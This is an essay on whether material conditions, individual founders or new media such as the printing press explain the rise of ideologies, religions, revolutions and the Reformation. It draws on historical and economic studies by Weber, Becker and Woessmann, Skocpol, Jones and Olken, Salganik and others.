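*Moral Capital* (2006), by the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, examines why British dislike of slavery turned into an organised campaign. Many people in Britain had disliked slavery for decades before anybody organised against it, so a change of opinion cannot be the whole explanation. Brown emphasises the crisis over the American colonies. Each side used slavery to discredit the other, with the British calling the colonists who demanded liberty slave-driving hypocrites, and the subject became a test of national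 character. After losing the war, Britain had a reason to prove its virtue. Evangelicals and Quakers each had their own reasons to campaign against the slave trade. The war also separated the Caribbean planters from their allies on the American mainland, and Brown suggests that abolition would have faced a much stronger slaveholding interest if the empire had held together.

The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), arguing that abolition could easily not have happened and that a technologically advanced world with widespread legal slavery was a real possibility. He can point to slavery's profitability, its presence in most earlier civilisations, and the unusual circumstances in which the British campaign formed.

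Part of this claim has good support. Work by Drescher and Eltis makes it hard to argue that economic decline alone would soon have ended British slavery. But the profitability of slavery in 1807 rules out only that one cause. Others could have ended it in the two centuries since, such as slave revolts, the politics of free labour, or a similar campaign that started later. Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780 and revolutionary France abolished colonial slavery in 1794, which may suggest that abolition could come about in several ways. However, these events had partly shared origins, since reformers on both sides of the Atlantic read the same books and wrote to each other, so we cannot tell from these few cases how often abolition would happen if history ran again.

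### Did Protestantism make people richer?

In his best-known work, *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), Weber reversed Marx's order of cause and effect by asking whether a doctrine had changed the economy. He argued that Protestants, above all Calvinists, came to see worldly work as a calling from God, so they worked hard, spent little on themselves and thereby accumulated capital. Economists have since used German records to test a broad version of this thesis, that Protestantism made places richer.

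Germany's religious division was a natural experiment, a historical accident that exposed some places or people to a cause and not others. From 1555, the ruler of each territory could impose a religion on everyone in it. Whether most people lived in a Protestant or Catholic area therefore had nothing to do with their own habits or talents, and the boundaries between these areas had hardly moved three centuries later.

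In *Was Weber Wrong?* (2009), the economists Becker and Woessmann studied the 452 counties of Prussia in the 1870s and 1880s and proposed that literacy explained why Protestant areas were more prosperous. Martin Luther wanted every Christian to read the Bible and urged towns to open schools for girls as well as boys. In the 1871 census, literacy was 8 percentage points higher in all-Protestant counties than in all-Catholic ones.

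That difference might have existed before the Reformation. To deal with this, Becker and Woessmann used each county's distance from Wittenberg, the town where Luther taught. Protestantism had spread outwards from it roughly in circles, and for every extra 100 kilometres a county's Protestant share was 9.5 points lower. Distance had no detectable relation to where trading cities, universities, monasteries and schools had stood before 1517. If distance affected later literacy only through Protestantism, the part of a county's Protestant share that distance predicts can be used to estimate the effect of religion. On this estimate Protestantism raised literacy by 18.9 points. It also raised prosperity, but hardly any of that effect remained after Becker and Woessmann subtracted what literacy would explain:

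| Measure | All-Protestant compared with all-Catholic county | Difference left after allowing for literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax per head | 0.59 marks higher (30% of the average) | 0.12 marks higher |
| Pay of male schoolteachers | 10.5% higher | 1.4% lower |
| Share of workers outside agriculture | 8.2 points higher | 0.9 points lower |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. The subtraction depends on how much literacy itself raises income, and Becker and Woessmann had no natural experiment to measure that. They tried values from 40% below to 40% above their estimate and reached the same conclusion with every value.

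Cantoni (2013), in *The Economic Effects of the Protestant Reformation*, took a longer view, with population figures for 272 German cities from 1300 to 1900. Before industrialisation, prosperous cities attracted people, so size is a reasonable indicator of prosperity. His simplest model is

*log size of city i in year t = cityᵢ + yearₜ + α × Protestantᵢ × after1517ₜ + error*

The city term accounts for permanent advantages, such as a river, and the year term accounts for events that affected all cities at once. *α* then measures the average difference that opened up between Protestant and Catholic cities after the Reformation began. Cantoni estimates it at 0.022, or about 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. When he lets the effect vary over time, the upper ends of the confidence intervals imply that Protestant cities were at most 22–49% larger. By comparison, earlier research had found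 that being an Atlantic port made European cities two to three times as large. Cantoni also found no substantial advantage among the 21 Calvinist cities, where Weber's argument should apply best, or when he used distance from Wittenberg, as Becker and Woessmann had.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Most Prussian counties were rural, and the income tax figures leave out the 26 urban ones. Cantoni explains the difference by arguing that literacy mattered for spreading industry to the countryside in the late nineteenth century, whereas Catholic cities had long had fairly literate populations.

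A third study questions whether religion was the cause even in the countryside. Many Catholics in Prussia were Poles, and the German state discriminated against them in schooling, public employment and land policy. In *Weber Revisited*, Kersting, Wohnsiedler and Wolf (2019) found that income, savings and literacy differed between Germans and Poles, but not between Protestants and Catholics. Among Germans alone, the religious gap in literacy was negligible. They also found that Protestantism had no significant effect on savings, the mechanism Weber stressed. Becker and Woessmann had reported that their results held after controlling for the mainly Polish-speaking provinces, so the disagreement may depend partly on how one measures ethnicity.

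These results count against a general Protestant work ethic in Germany. They are weaker evidence against Weber's own thesis, since he thought Luther's idea of a calling was still traditional and he was writing about the origins of capitalism, not incomes in the 1870s. They also don't rule out economic effects of religion in general. *Religion and Growth* (Becker, Rubin and Woessmann, 2024) reviews research in which religion helps or hinders growth through thrift, schooling, population and technology.

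### Where did moralising religions come from?

Many early gods wanted sacrifices and cared little about how people treated each other. Later religions taught that a god, or an impersonal law such as karma, punishes wrongdoing. Several of the most influential date from the so-called Axial Age, roughly 800 to 200 BC, when Buddhism, early Confucianism and much of the Hebrew Bible took shape.

Nicolas Baumard and colleagues offered a material explanation in 2015, using estimates of how much energy people in each society captured per day as food, fuel and animal power. *Material security, life history, and moralistic religions* reports that higher energy capture predicted the emergence of moralistic religions. Baumard's team suggests that people who feel secure can be more patient, so they favour doctrines of self-control and cooperation over ones that promise wealth or victory. On this account,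 the preachers of restraint may have been repeating old ideas to people who had become willing to hear them.

*Why did doctrinal religions first appear in the Northern Subtropical Zone?* describes a study with the opposite result. Botero and colleagues found that, among nearly 600 societies, belief in a divinely backed moral code was more likely where resources were scarce and the climate unstable. The two studies measured different things, since Baumard and colleagues looked at a handful of ancient civilisations and Botero and colleagues at societies that ethnographers had described, but affluence and scarcity cannot both be the general explanation.

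A rival theory gives ideas a larger role. According to the "Big Gods" hypothesis, belief in watchful, punishing gods let strangers trust each other, which made large societies possible. Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, using Seshat, a databank of coded information about past societies. They reported that moralising gods usually appeared after a society had become complex, typically once it had more than about a million people. Standardised rituals generally appeared earlier than the gods. If these findings are right, moralising gods could not have caused the first large societies, though they may have helped hold empires together.

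*Nature* published this paper in 2019, and the team retracted it two years later. For most of the early centuries in the dataset, no one knows whether people believed in moralising gods, and the original analysis counted unknown as absent. Beheim, Atkinson and Bulbulia (2021) argued in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* that this choice produced the result. When they handled the gaps differently, moralising gods came first. The problem is worse than ordinary missing data because a belief about divine punishment leaves little trace until someone writes it down, and writing tends to appear in complex societies.

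Retraction Watch reports that the team withdrew the paper after a reanalysis weakened its conclusions. The team (Whitehouse, François and colleagues) published a corrected and extended version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, and maintained that the corrected analyses confirmed its original finding about the order of events.

The group's later study, *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022), added other possible causes, including warfare, farming and herding. It concluded that warfare between groups, supported by the available resources, did much to produce both complex societies and moralising religions. The two would then occur together because they share causes, without either producing the other. This is the best-developed material account of the three, but it rests on the same patchy record, and many of the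 scholars who assembled the data also ran the tests. At most it explains why a broad type of religion arose, not why the Buddha and Confucius taught different doctrines.

### Do revolutions need revolutionaries?

The sociologist Theda Skocpol made the most influential case against the importance of revolutionary ideas in *States and Social Revolutions* (1979). She compared the French Revolution of 1789, the Russian Revolution of 1917 and the Chinese Revolution of 1911–1949, and argued that revolutions do not happen because a movement sets out to make one.

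In Skocpol's account, the monarchies of France, Russia and China each came under military pressure from stronger or more advanced rivals and needed more revenue or deeper reform. Landed elites in France and China were strong enough to block the reforms, and defeat in the First World War broke Russia's army. Once the central state collapsed, peasants who had their own village institutions could rise against their landlords, and new leaders built a stronger state. Skocpol tested this account against countries that had no such revolution, such as Prussia and Japan. Both faced similar pressure from abroad, but their landowners could not obstruct the government, which carried out reforms from above.

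She accepted that doctrines such as Jacobinism and Marxism–Leninism kept revolutionary leaders united and helped them recruit, but the doctrines were poor predictors of how revolutions turned out. The Bolsheviks, for example, came to power promising rule by workers' councils but built a highly centralised state, because war and economic collapse left them few other ways to keep power.

The historian William Sewell objected in 1985 that this left out what was most distinctive about the French case. On the night of 4 August 1789, with peasants attacking manor houses, the National Assembly began to abolish feudal dues. Fear of the peasants can explain that concession, but not why the deputies went on to give up the privileges of provinces and towns, the sale of public offices and much else that no peasant had threatened. Sewell argued that the deputies shared an Enlightenment picture of the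 nation as a body of equal citizens under natural law, and that no system of privilege was compatible with it. He thought ideology should count as a structure too, because it shaped what everyone in the Assembly could imagine, whatever any one of them intended.

Skocpol conceded in her reply that ideas deserved more attention than she had given them, but she refused to treat ideology as a single structure covering a whole society. She distinguished cultural idioms, which are long-standing ways of speaking and thinking that many groups share, from ideologies, which identifiable people put together to use in political argument. She argued that historians should show who used which argument, against whom, and with what effect. They should not infer a revolution's result from its leaders' programme, she argued, since the leaders had to struggle with rivals and rarely got what they had planned.

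The Iranian revolution of 1979 was a harder case for Skocpol. The Shah's army had not lost a war and his government had plenty of oil money, yet his regime fell. Skocpol acknowledged in a 1982 article that if any mass movement had deliberately made a revolution, it was Iran's. Shia Islam supplied the networks of mosques and bazaars through which people organised, and stories of martyrdom that gave them reasons to face the army's guns. She still gave a large role to a structural cause, the state's reliance on oil revenue, which left it with few ties to its own people. Three or four revolutions are too few to separate the effects of war, state finances, village institutions and belief with confidence.

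### Three questions about one movement

Much of this dispute comes from treating three questions as one: why a movement of a certain kind arose at all, why it arose when and where it did, and why it had the content it had. We may answer one well and still learn very little about the others.

The evidence is strongest on why movements arose when and where they did. Defeat in war helps to explain why Russia had a revolution in 1917, and the American crisis helps to explain why the British organised against the slave trade in the 1780s, after many had disliked it for decades. Both are material conditions, though neither is purely economic. Explanations that rely on the economy alone have held up less well. Williams proposed a specific economic cause for abolition, but the trade figures count against it.

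The most useful evidence on whether a movement would have arisen without a given founder, idea or medium is whether similar movements arose independently. Moralising religions arose in several distant civilisations, so some common condition probably favoured them, though scholars disagree about whether it was affluence, scarcity, size or war. Organised mass campaigns against slavery arose within one network of people who read each other's work, so they are not independent cases. MacAskill could be right that these campaigns might never have happened, but nobody has evidence that would settle it. The same problem applies to whether someone else would have done what individuals such as Lay and Clarkson did.

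The evidence on the content of movements is mostly interpretive, and it favours Weber's view that ideas act like switchmen, setting the track along which interests push people. When the tsar fell, liberals, moderate socialists and Bolsheviks all had programmes for Russia, and the collapse of the state did not determine which would prevail. The Bolsheviks' organisation and their promises of peace and land mattered a great deal, but Russia got a one-party state with a Marxist doctrine because that party won rather than another. Interests still set limits, since a programme that offered nothing to soldiers or peasants would have had little chance. Within those limits, whoever has a doctrine ready when an old order breaks down can have a large effect, and a new source of doctrines, human or machine, could matter most at such times.

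The German studies cover a later stage, after rulers had imposed the doctrine. If Becker and Woessmann are right, the doctrine's main economic effect came through schooling, which Luther had demanded so that Christians could read the Bible.

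## Did particular founders matter, or would others have taken their place?

When an old order breaks down, more than one person may have a doctrine ready. If Thomas Clarkson had not entered the 1785 essay competition, somebody else might have organised the campaign against the slave trade a few years later, or nobody might have. To judge whether a founder, idea or medium mattered, we need a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without them.

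In his lectures of 1840, the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle took the extreme position that everything people had accomplished was the outward result of the thoughts of great men, whose history was therefore the "soul of the whole world's history". Marxists developed the opposite position most fully.

### Engels and Plekhanov on substitutes

Friedrich Engels made the Marxist argument that individuals are replaceable in a letter of January 1894, *Engels to Borgius*. He agreed that it was pure accident that Napoleon in particular became dictator of France. But he argued that war had exhausted the French Republic and made a military dictator necessary, so without Napoleon another man would have filled the place. In his view, a society in such need always finds a substitute, "good or bad", in the long run. As proof he listed Caesar, Augustus and Cromwell, who he said had each appeared when needed.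 He also thought somebody was bound to discover the materialist theory of history without his friend Marx, because French historians such as François Guizot had been working towards one and the American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan had reached one separately.

The list of dictators proves little, because the only evidence that Caesar was necessary is that he appeared. The list also leaves out societies that needed a rescuer and never got one. Morgan is better evidence, because when two people reach an idea independently, neither was indispensable to it. But Morgan wrote no manifesto and organised no party, so his example shows at most that someone else could have written the theory, not that someone else could have founded the movement.

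Engels also conceded that the closer a field comes to "pure abstract ideology", the more accidents it shows and the more its course zigzags around that of the economy. So even on his account, individuals should matter most in the making of doctrines.

In his 1898 essay *The Role of the Individual in History*, Georgi Plekhanov, who helped bring Marxism to Russia, took up the critic Sainte-Beuve's question of how the French Revolution would have ended if a falling brick had killed Robespierre or a bullet had killed Bonaparte. Plekhanov answered that if Robespierre had died in January 1793, somebody else would have led his party. He thought the party would probably still have defeated its rivals and would certainly still have lost power, perhaps a few months earlier or later. If Bonaparte had died in Italy, the politicians who wanted a "good sword" to restore order would have picked another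 general. They had already considered Moreau, MacDonald and Bernadotte.

Plekhanov admitted that a more peaceful general than Napoleon might not have roused all of Europe against himself. The Bourbon kings would then never have returned, and Louis-Philippe might have taken the throne in 1820 or 1825 instead of 1830. But Plekhanov thought these differences would have changed only individual features of events, and that the general trend, which brought the bourgeoisie to power, would have been the same.

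Plekhanov also explained why great men seem irreplaceable. Once Napoleon held power, no other general could show what he would have done in the same position. We therefore credit Napoleon personally with the social forces that brought him to power. Plekhanov called this an optical illusion. In 1789, four men who later became marshals of France were an actor, a dyer, a barber and a peddler. If the old order had lasted, nobody would have suspected that they had military talent. People who could have founded ideologies may be just as hard to identify.

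Whether Plekhanov is right depends on how broadly one describes the outcome. Many generals could probably have restored order in France, but far fewer would have invaded Russia, and many people died in that invasion. Industrial Europe would very probably have had a workers' movement without Marx. It is much less clear that the movement would have expected a revolution or had a theory of history that predicted one.

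### James and Hook on what a substitute cannot supply

In *Great Men and their Environment* (1880), the American philosopher and psychologist William James attacked the idea that someone else would have taken a great man's place. He was arguing against Herbert Spencer, a British social theorist who held that a society must make the great man before he can remake it. James asked whether Spencer believed that if Shakespeare had died in infancy, another mother in Stratford would have had to produce "a duplicate copy of him".

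James argued by analogy with Darwin, who asked whether the environment would preserve or destroy an animal's unusual features without trying to explain why the animal was born with them. James thought that students of society should treat exceptional people in the same way. Social conditions don't produce these people but affect which of them succeed, and those who succeed then change the conditions. Success therefore also depends on timing. James thought that the crusade preacher Peter the Hermit would have ended up in an asylum in the nineteenth century, and that John Stuart Mill would have died unknown in the tenth.

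James accused Spencer's followers of confusing necessary conditions with sufficient ones. Wide trade may have been necessary for Greek thought, but it wasn't sufficient, since the Phoenicians traded widely too. James allowed that an observer could have predicted the unification of Germany and Italy, if somebody started it. But he thought nobody could have predicted that one state would dominate the others in both countries, because that depended on men like Bismarck and Cavour happening to hold office at the same time.

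Some of James's evidence has the same fault as Engels's. He argued that Sardinia and Corsica were obscure because they lacked able patriots, but he inferred that lack from their obscurity. Corsica did have such a patriot, Pasquale Paoli, who governed it as an independent republic from 1755 until France conquered it in 1769.

In *The Hero in History*, the American philosopher and former Marxist Sidney Hook (1943) observed that Engels had in effect answered yes to James's teasing question about Shakespeare. Hook asked what guarantees that a great man will appear just because society needs one. A Marxist reviewer, A.A.B. (1943), replied in *The Philosophy of History and Necessity* that Marx had never claimed a guarantee from outside history, and that historical necessity could be proved only in practice, partly by checking whether society had moved in the direction Marx said it would. The theory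 has done poorly on that test, since no advanced industrial country has had the workers' revolution that Marx expected.

The Spectator's *Analysis of the Hero* (1945) summarises Hook's distinction between two kinds of influential person. An "eventful" man, such as the emperor Constantine, who converted to Christianity, changes history because of his position, without having exceptional qualities. An "event-making" man, such as Lenin, does so because of his exceptional qualities. Columbus was neither, despite his courage, because Europeans would have reached America without him.

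Hook's test case was Russia in 1917. He considered the February revolution, which removed the tsar, inevitable, but thought the Bolshevik seizure of power in October depended on Lenin. There is good evidence for the second claim. Two of Lenin's closest colleagues, Zinoviev and Kamenev, voted against the insurrection. Even Leon Trotsky, a Marxist who did much to organise it, wrote in his diary in 1935 that he doubted he could have overcome the other leaders' resistance without Lenin.

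The reviewer in The Spectator objected that Hook's categories leave out thinkers such as Rousseau and Marx. This is a serious gap for a study of ideologies. A thinker's influence comes through other people, often after the thinker's death, and there is rarely a single decision to examine like the one in October 1917.

### What happens when leaders die suddenly

Comparing countries before and after a change of leader is not enough to measure a leader's effect, because events also influence when leaders are replaced. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* points out that coups are less likely when an economy is growing well, and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election during recessions.

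To get around this problem, Jones and Olken (2005) studied national leaders who died in office of illness or in accidents, in *Do Leaders Matter?*. The timing of such deaths should be unrelated to the economy. Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?* reports that the study found 77 such leaders since the Second World War, 57 of them from countries with enough economic data. Jones and Olken compared growth over periods of three to seven years before and after each death.

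Replacing a leader can help or harm an economy, so the average change could be zero even if leaders matter a great deal. The test therefore squares the changes. In simplified form, with growth averaged over *T* years on each side of a death and *σ²* as the normal variance of a country's yearly growth, it calculates

*J = average of (growth after − growth before)² ÷ (2σ² / T)*

*J* should be about 1 if leaders make no difference and larger if they do. Jones and Olken found larger changes than chance would produce, and the effect was strongest in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints. According to *Leader Value Added*, their result implies that leaders' contributions to annual growth have a standard deviation of around 1.5 percentage points, which is large for most economies.

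The small sample included only 22 democratic leaders, so a real effect in democracies could have gone undetected. *Leader Value Added* also notes that the result provides little information about any particular leader. Economic growth is also very different from belief, and most of these leaders were not founders.

*Hit or Miss?* (2009), a later study by the same economists, is closer to Sainte-Beuve's question about the bullet. It covers 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders since 1875, 59 of them successful. Once someone has fired a gun or thrown a bomb, whether the leader dies is largely a matter of luck, so the failed attempts show what would probably have happened if the leaders who were killed had survived. Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed. This suggests that an autocrat's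 replacement often governs differently, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Engels.

### Leaders who tried to change loyalties

Leaders of a movement usually share their followers' views, which makes it hard to tell whether they created the followers' enthusiasm or only voiced it. *Leadership in Social Movements* (Dippel and Heblich, 2021) examines a case where the leaders came from elsewhere. German governments expelled leaders of the failed revolution of 1848–49, and many of these "Forty-Eighters" settled in the United States, where they campaigned against slavery through local newspapers and social clubs. During the Civil War, Union Army enlistment was two-thirds higher in towns where they had settled, and companies in which they served had lower desertion rates.

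A failed German revolution explains why these leaders were in America, but not why they chose one town over another. They may have preferred places where opposition to slavery was already strong. Dippel and Heblich could adjust for recorded differences between towns, but not for every difference in local opinion. Their result also concerns how many people acted on a cause, which is easier to change than their values. Even so, an increase of two-thirds is large, and the lower desertion rates suggest that the leaders' influence lasted beyond enlistment.

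These exiles also show how much conditions matter. They lost in Germany in 1849, but in the 1860s they helped the winning side in America with much the same talents and many of the same principles.

Lydia Assouad's *Charismatic Leaders and Nation Building* (2020) comes closer to measuring a change of identity. Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic, toured the country in the 1920s and 1930s to promote a new national identity. Assouad compared the first names parents gave children in districts he visited with those in other districts, before and after the visits. After a visit, more parents chose names in "Pure Turkish", a version of the language from which the state was trying to remove Arabic and Persian words.

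Names are a good measure because they are personal and last a lifetime. Atatürk may have visited districts that were already changing, though comparing trends before the visits helps to check for this. He also ruled the country, so some parents may have chosen a name to please the authorities, as Kuran's theory of preference falsification would predict. The study shows that his visits changed behaviour where he went, but not whether another general would have built a similar republic.

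### Marx without the Russian Revolution

Founders can also owe their importance to people who come after them. Phillip Magness and Michael Makovi tried to measure this for Marx in *The Mainstreaming of Marx* (2023) by estimating how often books would have mentioned him if the Bolsheviks had never taken power.

They used a method called synthetic control. From Google's database of digitised books, they took the yearly frequency of Marx's name and of many other authors' names. They then gave the other authors weights, so that the weighted mix followed Marx's curve as closely as possible before 1917. This "synthetic Marx" stands in for a Marx without a Russian Revolution. If *Mₜ* is the frequency of Marx's name in year *t*, *Aⱼₜ* that of author *j*, and *wⱼ* the author's weight, then

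*estimated effect in year t = Mₜ − Σ wⱼAⱼₜ*

After 1917, mentions of Marx rose well above Magness and Makovi's estimate of what they would have been without the Russian Revolution. They concluded that his academic stature today is due in substantial part to political chance.

Critics replied that Marx was already a major figure. Germany's Social Democrats had adopted a Marxist programme in 1891 and won about a third of the national vote in 1912, more than any other party. Few other authors had inspired a movement of that size, so a mix of them may not show how Marx's fame would have grown as the movement grew. Any later event that helped Marx more than the authors in the mix, such as the Great Depression, also inflates the method's estimate of the revolution's effect. The data count all mentions, so a book that denounces Marx counts as much as one that follows him.

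The Russian Revolution very probably made Marx far more widely known, though how much more is uncertain. He was already the founder of a mass movement before it. Lenin depended on Marx's doctrine to hold his party together, so it is more useful to ask what each could have done without the other than to ask which of them mattered more.

### The Taiping Rebellion without Hong Xiuquan

Hong Xiuquan, a village schoolteacher in southern China, came to believe he was the younger brother of Jesus. His followers fought the ruling Qing dynasty from 1851 to 1864 in a civil war that killed perhaps 20 million people. The movement had several distinct ingredients, so it is a good case for asking what would have happened without each one.

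Hong belonged to the Hakka, a Chinese group with their own dialect who often farmed poor land and feuded with their neighbours. He repeatedly failed the civil service examinations. In 1836, while in Guangzhou to take them, he received a Christian tract by the Chinese convert Liang Fa and barely looked at it. After failing again in 1837, he fell ill and had visions in which an old man with a golden beard gave him a sword to fight demons. He read the tract properly only in 1843, after another failure, and concluded that the old man was God and that he himself was God's second son.

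Hong won few converts at home. His relative Feng Yunshan moved to a mountainous part of Guangxi province and preached to Hakka farmers, miners and charcoal burners. When Hong joined him there in 1847, he found about 2,000 worshippers, most of whom had never met him. Two local members, Yang Xiuqing and Xiao Chaogui, began to speak in trances as God and Jesus. Famine, banditry and feuds with neighbours then drove thousands to the group for protection. The government, which had recently lost the First Opium War to Britain, was slow to respond. In January 1851 the group proclaimed the Taiping Heavenly Kingdom, and two years later it captured Nanjing.

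| Element removed | Nearest substitute | What would probably have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hong's vision | Other prophets, including Yang and Xiao | A sect might still have formed, but Yang and Xiao would have had no divine family to speak for |
| The Christian tract | Buddhist prophecies, or secret societies' promises to restore the previous dynasty | Less hostility to Confucianism, and no new Christian order |
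| Feng's organising | Yang, later an able commander | The sect might have stayed too small for Yang ever to join |
| Hakka networks | Secret societies and local militias | Recruits with less trust in each other and no shared grievance |
| Famine, feuds and a weak state | None | Officials could probably have broken up the group while it was small |

Rebellion did not depend on Hong. In the same years the Nian rose in northern China, the Red Turbans in Guangdong and Muslim rebels in Yunnan, all without his doctrine. But none of these movements came as close to overthrowing the dynasty, and none tried to replace China's Confucian order with a new religion. Of everything Hong contributed, the content of his doctrine is the hardest to imagine coming from someone else. The tract was still far from enough to produce a movement like his, since missionaries and their helpers gave it to many examination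 candidates, most of whom failed as he did, and only Hong went on to found a kingdom.

The movement's later history suggests that organisers were hard to replace too. In 1856 Hong's allies killed Yang and thousands of his followers, and the kingdom never fully recovered. All these judgements are informed guesses, though, because the Taiping Rebellion happened only once.

### Founders who failed

Auguste Comte, the French philosopher who popularised the word "sociology", founded a Religion of Humanity around 1850 that worshipped humanity in place of God. He planned a priesthood, nine sacraments and a calendar of thirteen months named after figures such as Moses, Aristotle and Shakespeare. The biologist Thomas Huxley described the result as Catholicism minus Christianity. Comte was already famous, and his religion had much of what Weber thought a religion needs to outlive its founder, but it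 never became a mass movement. Small congregations formed in France, England and Brazil, and the Brazilian flag still carries the words "Order and Progress", which come from Comte's motto.

Books about how founders change the world seldom discuss people like Comte. This leads to survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted. Suppose that 1,000 people found new doctrines, 900 of them certain of their mission and 100 with doubts, and that 1% of each group succeeds. Certainty makes no difference here, but a biographer who studies only the ten successes will see that nine were certain and conclude that certainty leads to success.

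Failed founders are hard to compare with successful ones because most failures left few records. The ones we know about, like Comte, were unusually prominent, and even they differ too much from Marx or Muhammad for a simple comparison. A founder's failure is also weak evidence about the doctrine's appeal, as Granovetter's model of riots illustrates.

### When success depends on other people's choices

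Historians cannot rerun the 1840s to see whether a different doctrine would win, but Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran a similar test with pop songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), usually called the Music Lab experiment.

More than 14,000 people, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to see only the names of the bands and songs. They used these participants' choices to measure each song's quality, meaning how much people liked it without knowing what others thought. The others entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

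If quality alone decided success, a song would have had nearly the same share of downloads in every world. Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability by averaging the difference in each song's share across all 28 pairs of worlds. Seeing other people's choices made success less predictable and more unequal, with the most popular songs taking a larger share of downloads. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, which ranked the songs by popularity.

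The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by 52metro, which ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best had only about a 50% chance of finishing among the five most popular.

Some song was bound to come first in every world, much as Engels thought that some general was bound to rule France, but which song it was depended partly on the tastes of the first few listeners. An observer who saw only one world could easily have explained why the winner deserved to win, and would have been wrong in many cases. Historians risk the same mistake when they explain why an ideology succeeded.

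Downloading a free song is very different from joining a persecuted sect, though. People may examine a creed more carefully before they commit. But they may also care more about how many others have joined, since company makes the sacrifices easier. The songs also had no organisers to win people over, and a determined organiser might overcome a bad start.

In a follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested whether false popularity could become real. Once an initial ranking had formed, they reversed it for some new participants, so that the least popular songs appeared most popular. Many songs kept much of their false popularity, but the very best songs gradually recovered. Participants also downloaded fewer songs overall. Fake followers could therefore help a weak doctrine, though they could also make the audience somewhat less interested.

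If luck matters this much, the number of attempts matters too. Suppose each new doctrine had a one in a thousand chance of attracting a mass following, regardless of what happened to the others. With 1,000 doctrines, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. AI makes it easy to write 1,000 doctrines, but a serious attempt also needs organisers and followers, and rival doctrines compete for the same people, so the number of serious attempts would probably grow much more slowly than the number of texts.

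## How much did new media change what founders could do?

A founder's reach depends partly on the medium. Martin Luther called the printing press God's highest gift of grace, and Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, claimed in August 1933 that his party could not have taken power without the radio. Neither man could know how he would have done without the new medium. Economists and political scientists have tried to measure the effect of new media through natural experiments, comparing places that a medium reached with similar places that it did not.

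### The press and the Reformation

Luther was a friar and professor in the small town of Wittenberg when he began his public attack on the Catholic Church in 1517. Earlier reformers, such as Jan Hus in Bohemia, had made many of the same complaints, but the Church had crushed their movements or confined them to isolated sects. Unlike them, Luther could use the movable-type press, which Johannes Gutenberg had invented around 1450. Between 1517 and 1520, Luther's works sold over 300,000 copies. Most people could not read, but pedlars called out the titles of printed sheets and literate bystanders read the sheets aloud.

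European cities with a press by 1500 were slightly less likely to become Protestant than cities without one, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of printing. Printers had settled in large cities and in the seats of bishops and universities, where the Church was often strong. To account for this, *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2014) used each city's distance from Mainz, much as Becker and Woessmann had used distance from Wittenberg. Printing spread outwards from Mainz because the first printers were Gutenberg's assistants and partners, who kept the alloys for casting type secret. Rubin also allowed for each city's distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, the other early centre of reform.

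On this estimate, having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. In an earlier version of the paper, Rubin (2012) estimated a larger effect at first, 52 points by 1530 and 44 points by 1560. The effect probably shrank because more cities acquired presses and rulers increasingly decided a city's religion.

The main objection is that these figures depend heavily on the method. When Rubin adjusted for recorded differences between cities but did not use distance from Mainz, he found no clear effect by 1530, and effects of only 9 points by 1560 and 11 points by 1600. He attributes the gap between the estimates to unrecorded differences, such as how many people could read before printing arrived. That is plausible, and he found no sign that cities near Mainz had been growing faster or were more often the seats of bishops. But another statistical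 method he tried gave weaker results, with no detectable effect by 1600. Printing probably helped the Reformation, but how much is uncertain. Pettegree and Hall also warn in *Reformation and the Book* that what historians know about print in Germany may not hold for other countries.

A press could serve the Church or its critics, and the Church was one of the first large customers for printing. Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, therefore studied what printers chose to publish. They found that competition among a city's printers predicted the content of its books, and that cities which printed more Protestant material were more likely to change their institutions. Printers may have competed hardest where readers already wanted new ideas, so Dittmar and Seabold also looked at printers' deaths, which could open a local market to newcomers for reasons unrelated to religion.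 This helps to show that competition changed what printers published. It is weaker evidence that the books changed readers' minds, because competing printers also print what their customers already like.

### Luther's letters, visits and students

Luther also spread his ideas in person. In *Multiplex Network Ties and the Spatial Diffusion of Radical Innovations* (2020), Becker, Hsiao, Rubin and colleagues traced his ties to 300 cities in the Holy Roman Empire, the loose federation that covered most of Central Europe. They recorded which cities he had written to or visited by the end of 1522, just before the first cities formally adopted his reforms, and which had sent students to Wittenberg since 1517. They then checked which were Protestant by 1530.

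| Tie to Luther | Protestant by 1530, with the tie | Protestant by 1530, without it | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from Luther | 46% | 17% | 13.6 points |
| Visit by Luther | 50% | 16% | 18.6 points |
| Student at Wittenberg | 38% | 7% | 9.7 points |
| Any of these | 36% | 6% | 12.4 points |

The last column adjusts for printing, city size, universities, bishops, distance from Wittenberg and several other differences.

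Two neighbouring towns on Lake Constance show how ties to Wittenberg could matter. Konstanz and Überlingen were of similar size, and neither had a press in 1500. Konstanz was the seat of a bishop, so it should have been less likely to convert. But five of its young men studied at Wittenberg. One of them, Thomas Blarer, took part in the public burning of the papal decree against Luther. He came home in 1523, joined a circle of reformers and won a seat on the city council in 1525. Two years later Konstanz adopted the Reformation and drove out its bishop. Überlingen sent no students, burned Luther's books, arrested visiting preachers and stayed Catholic.

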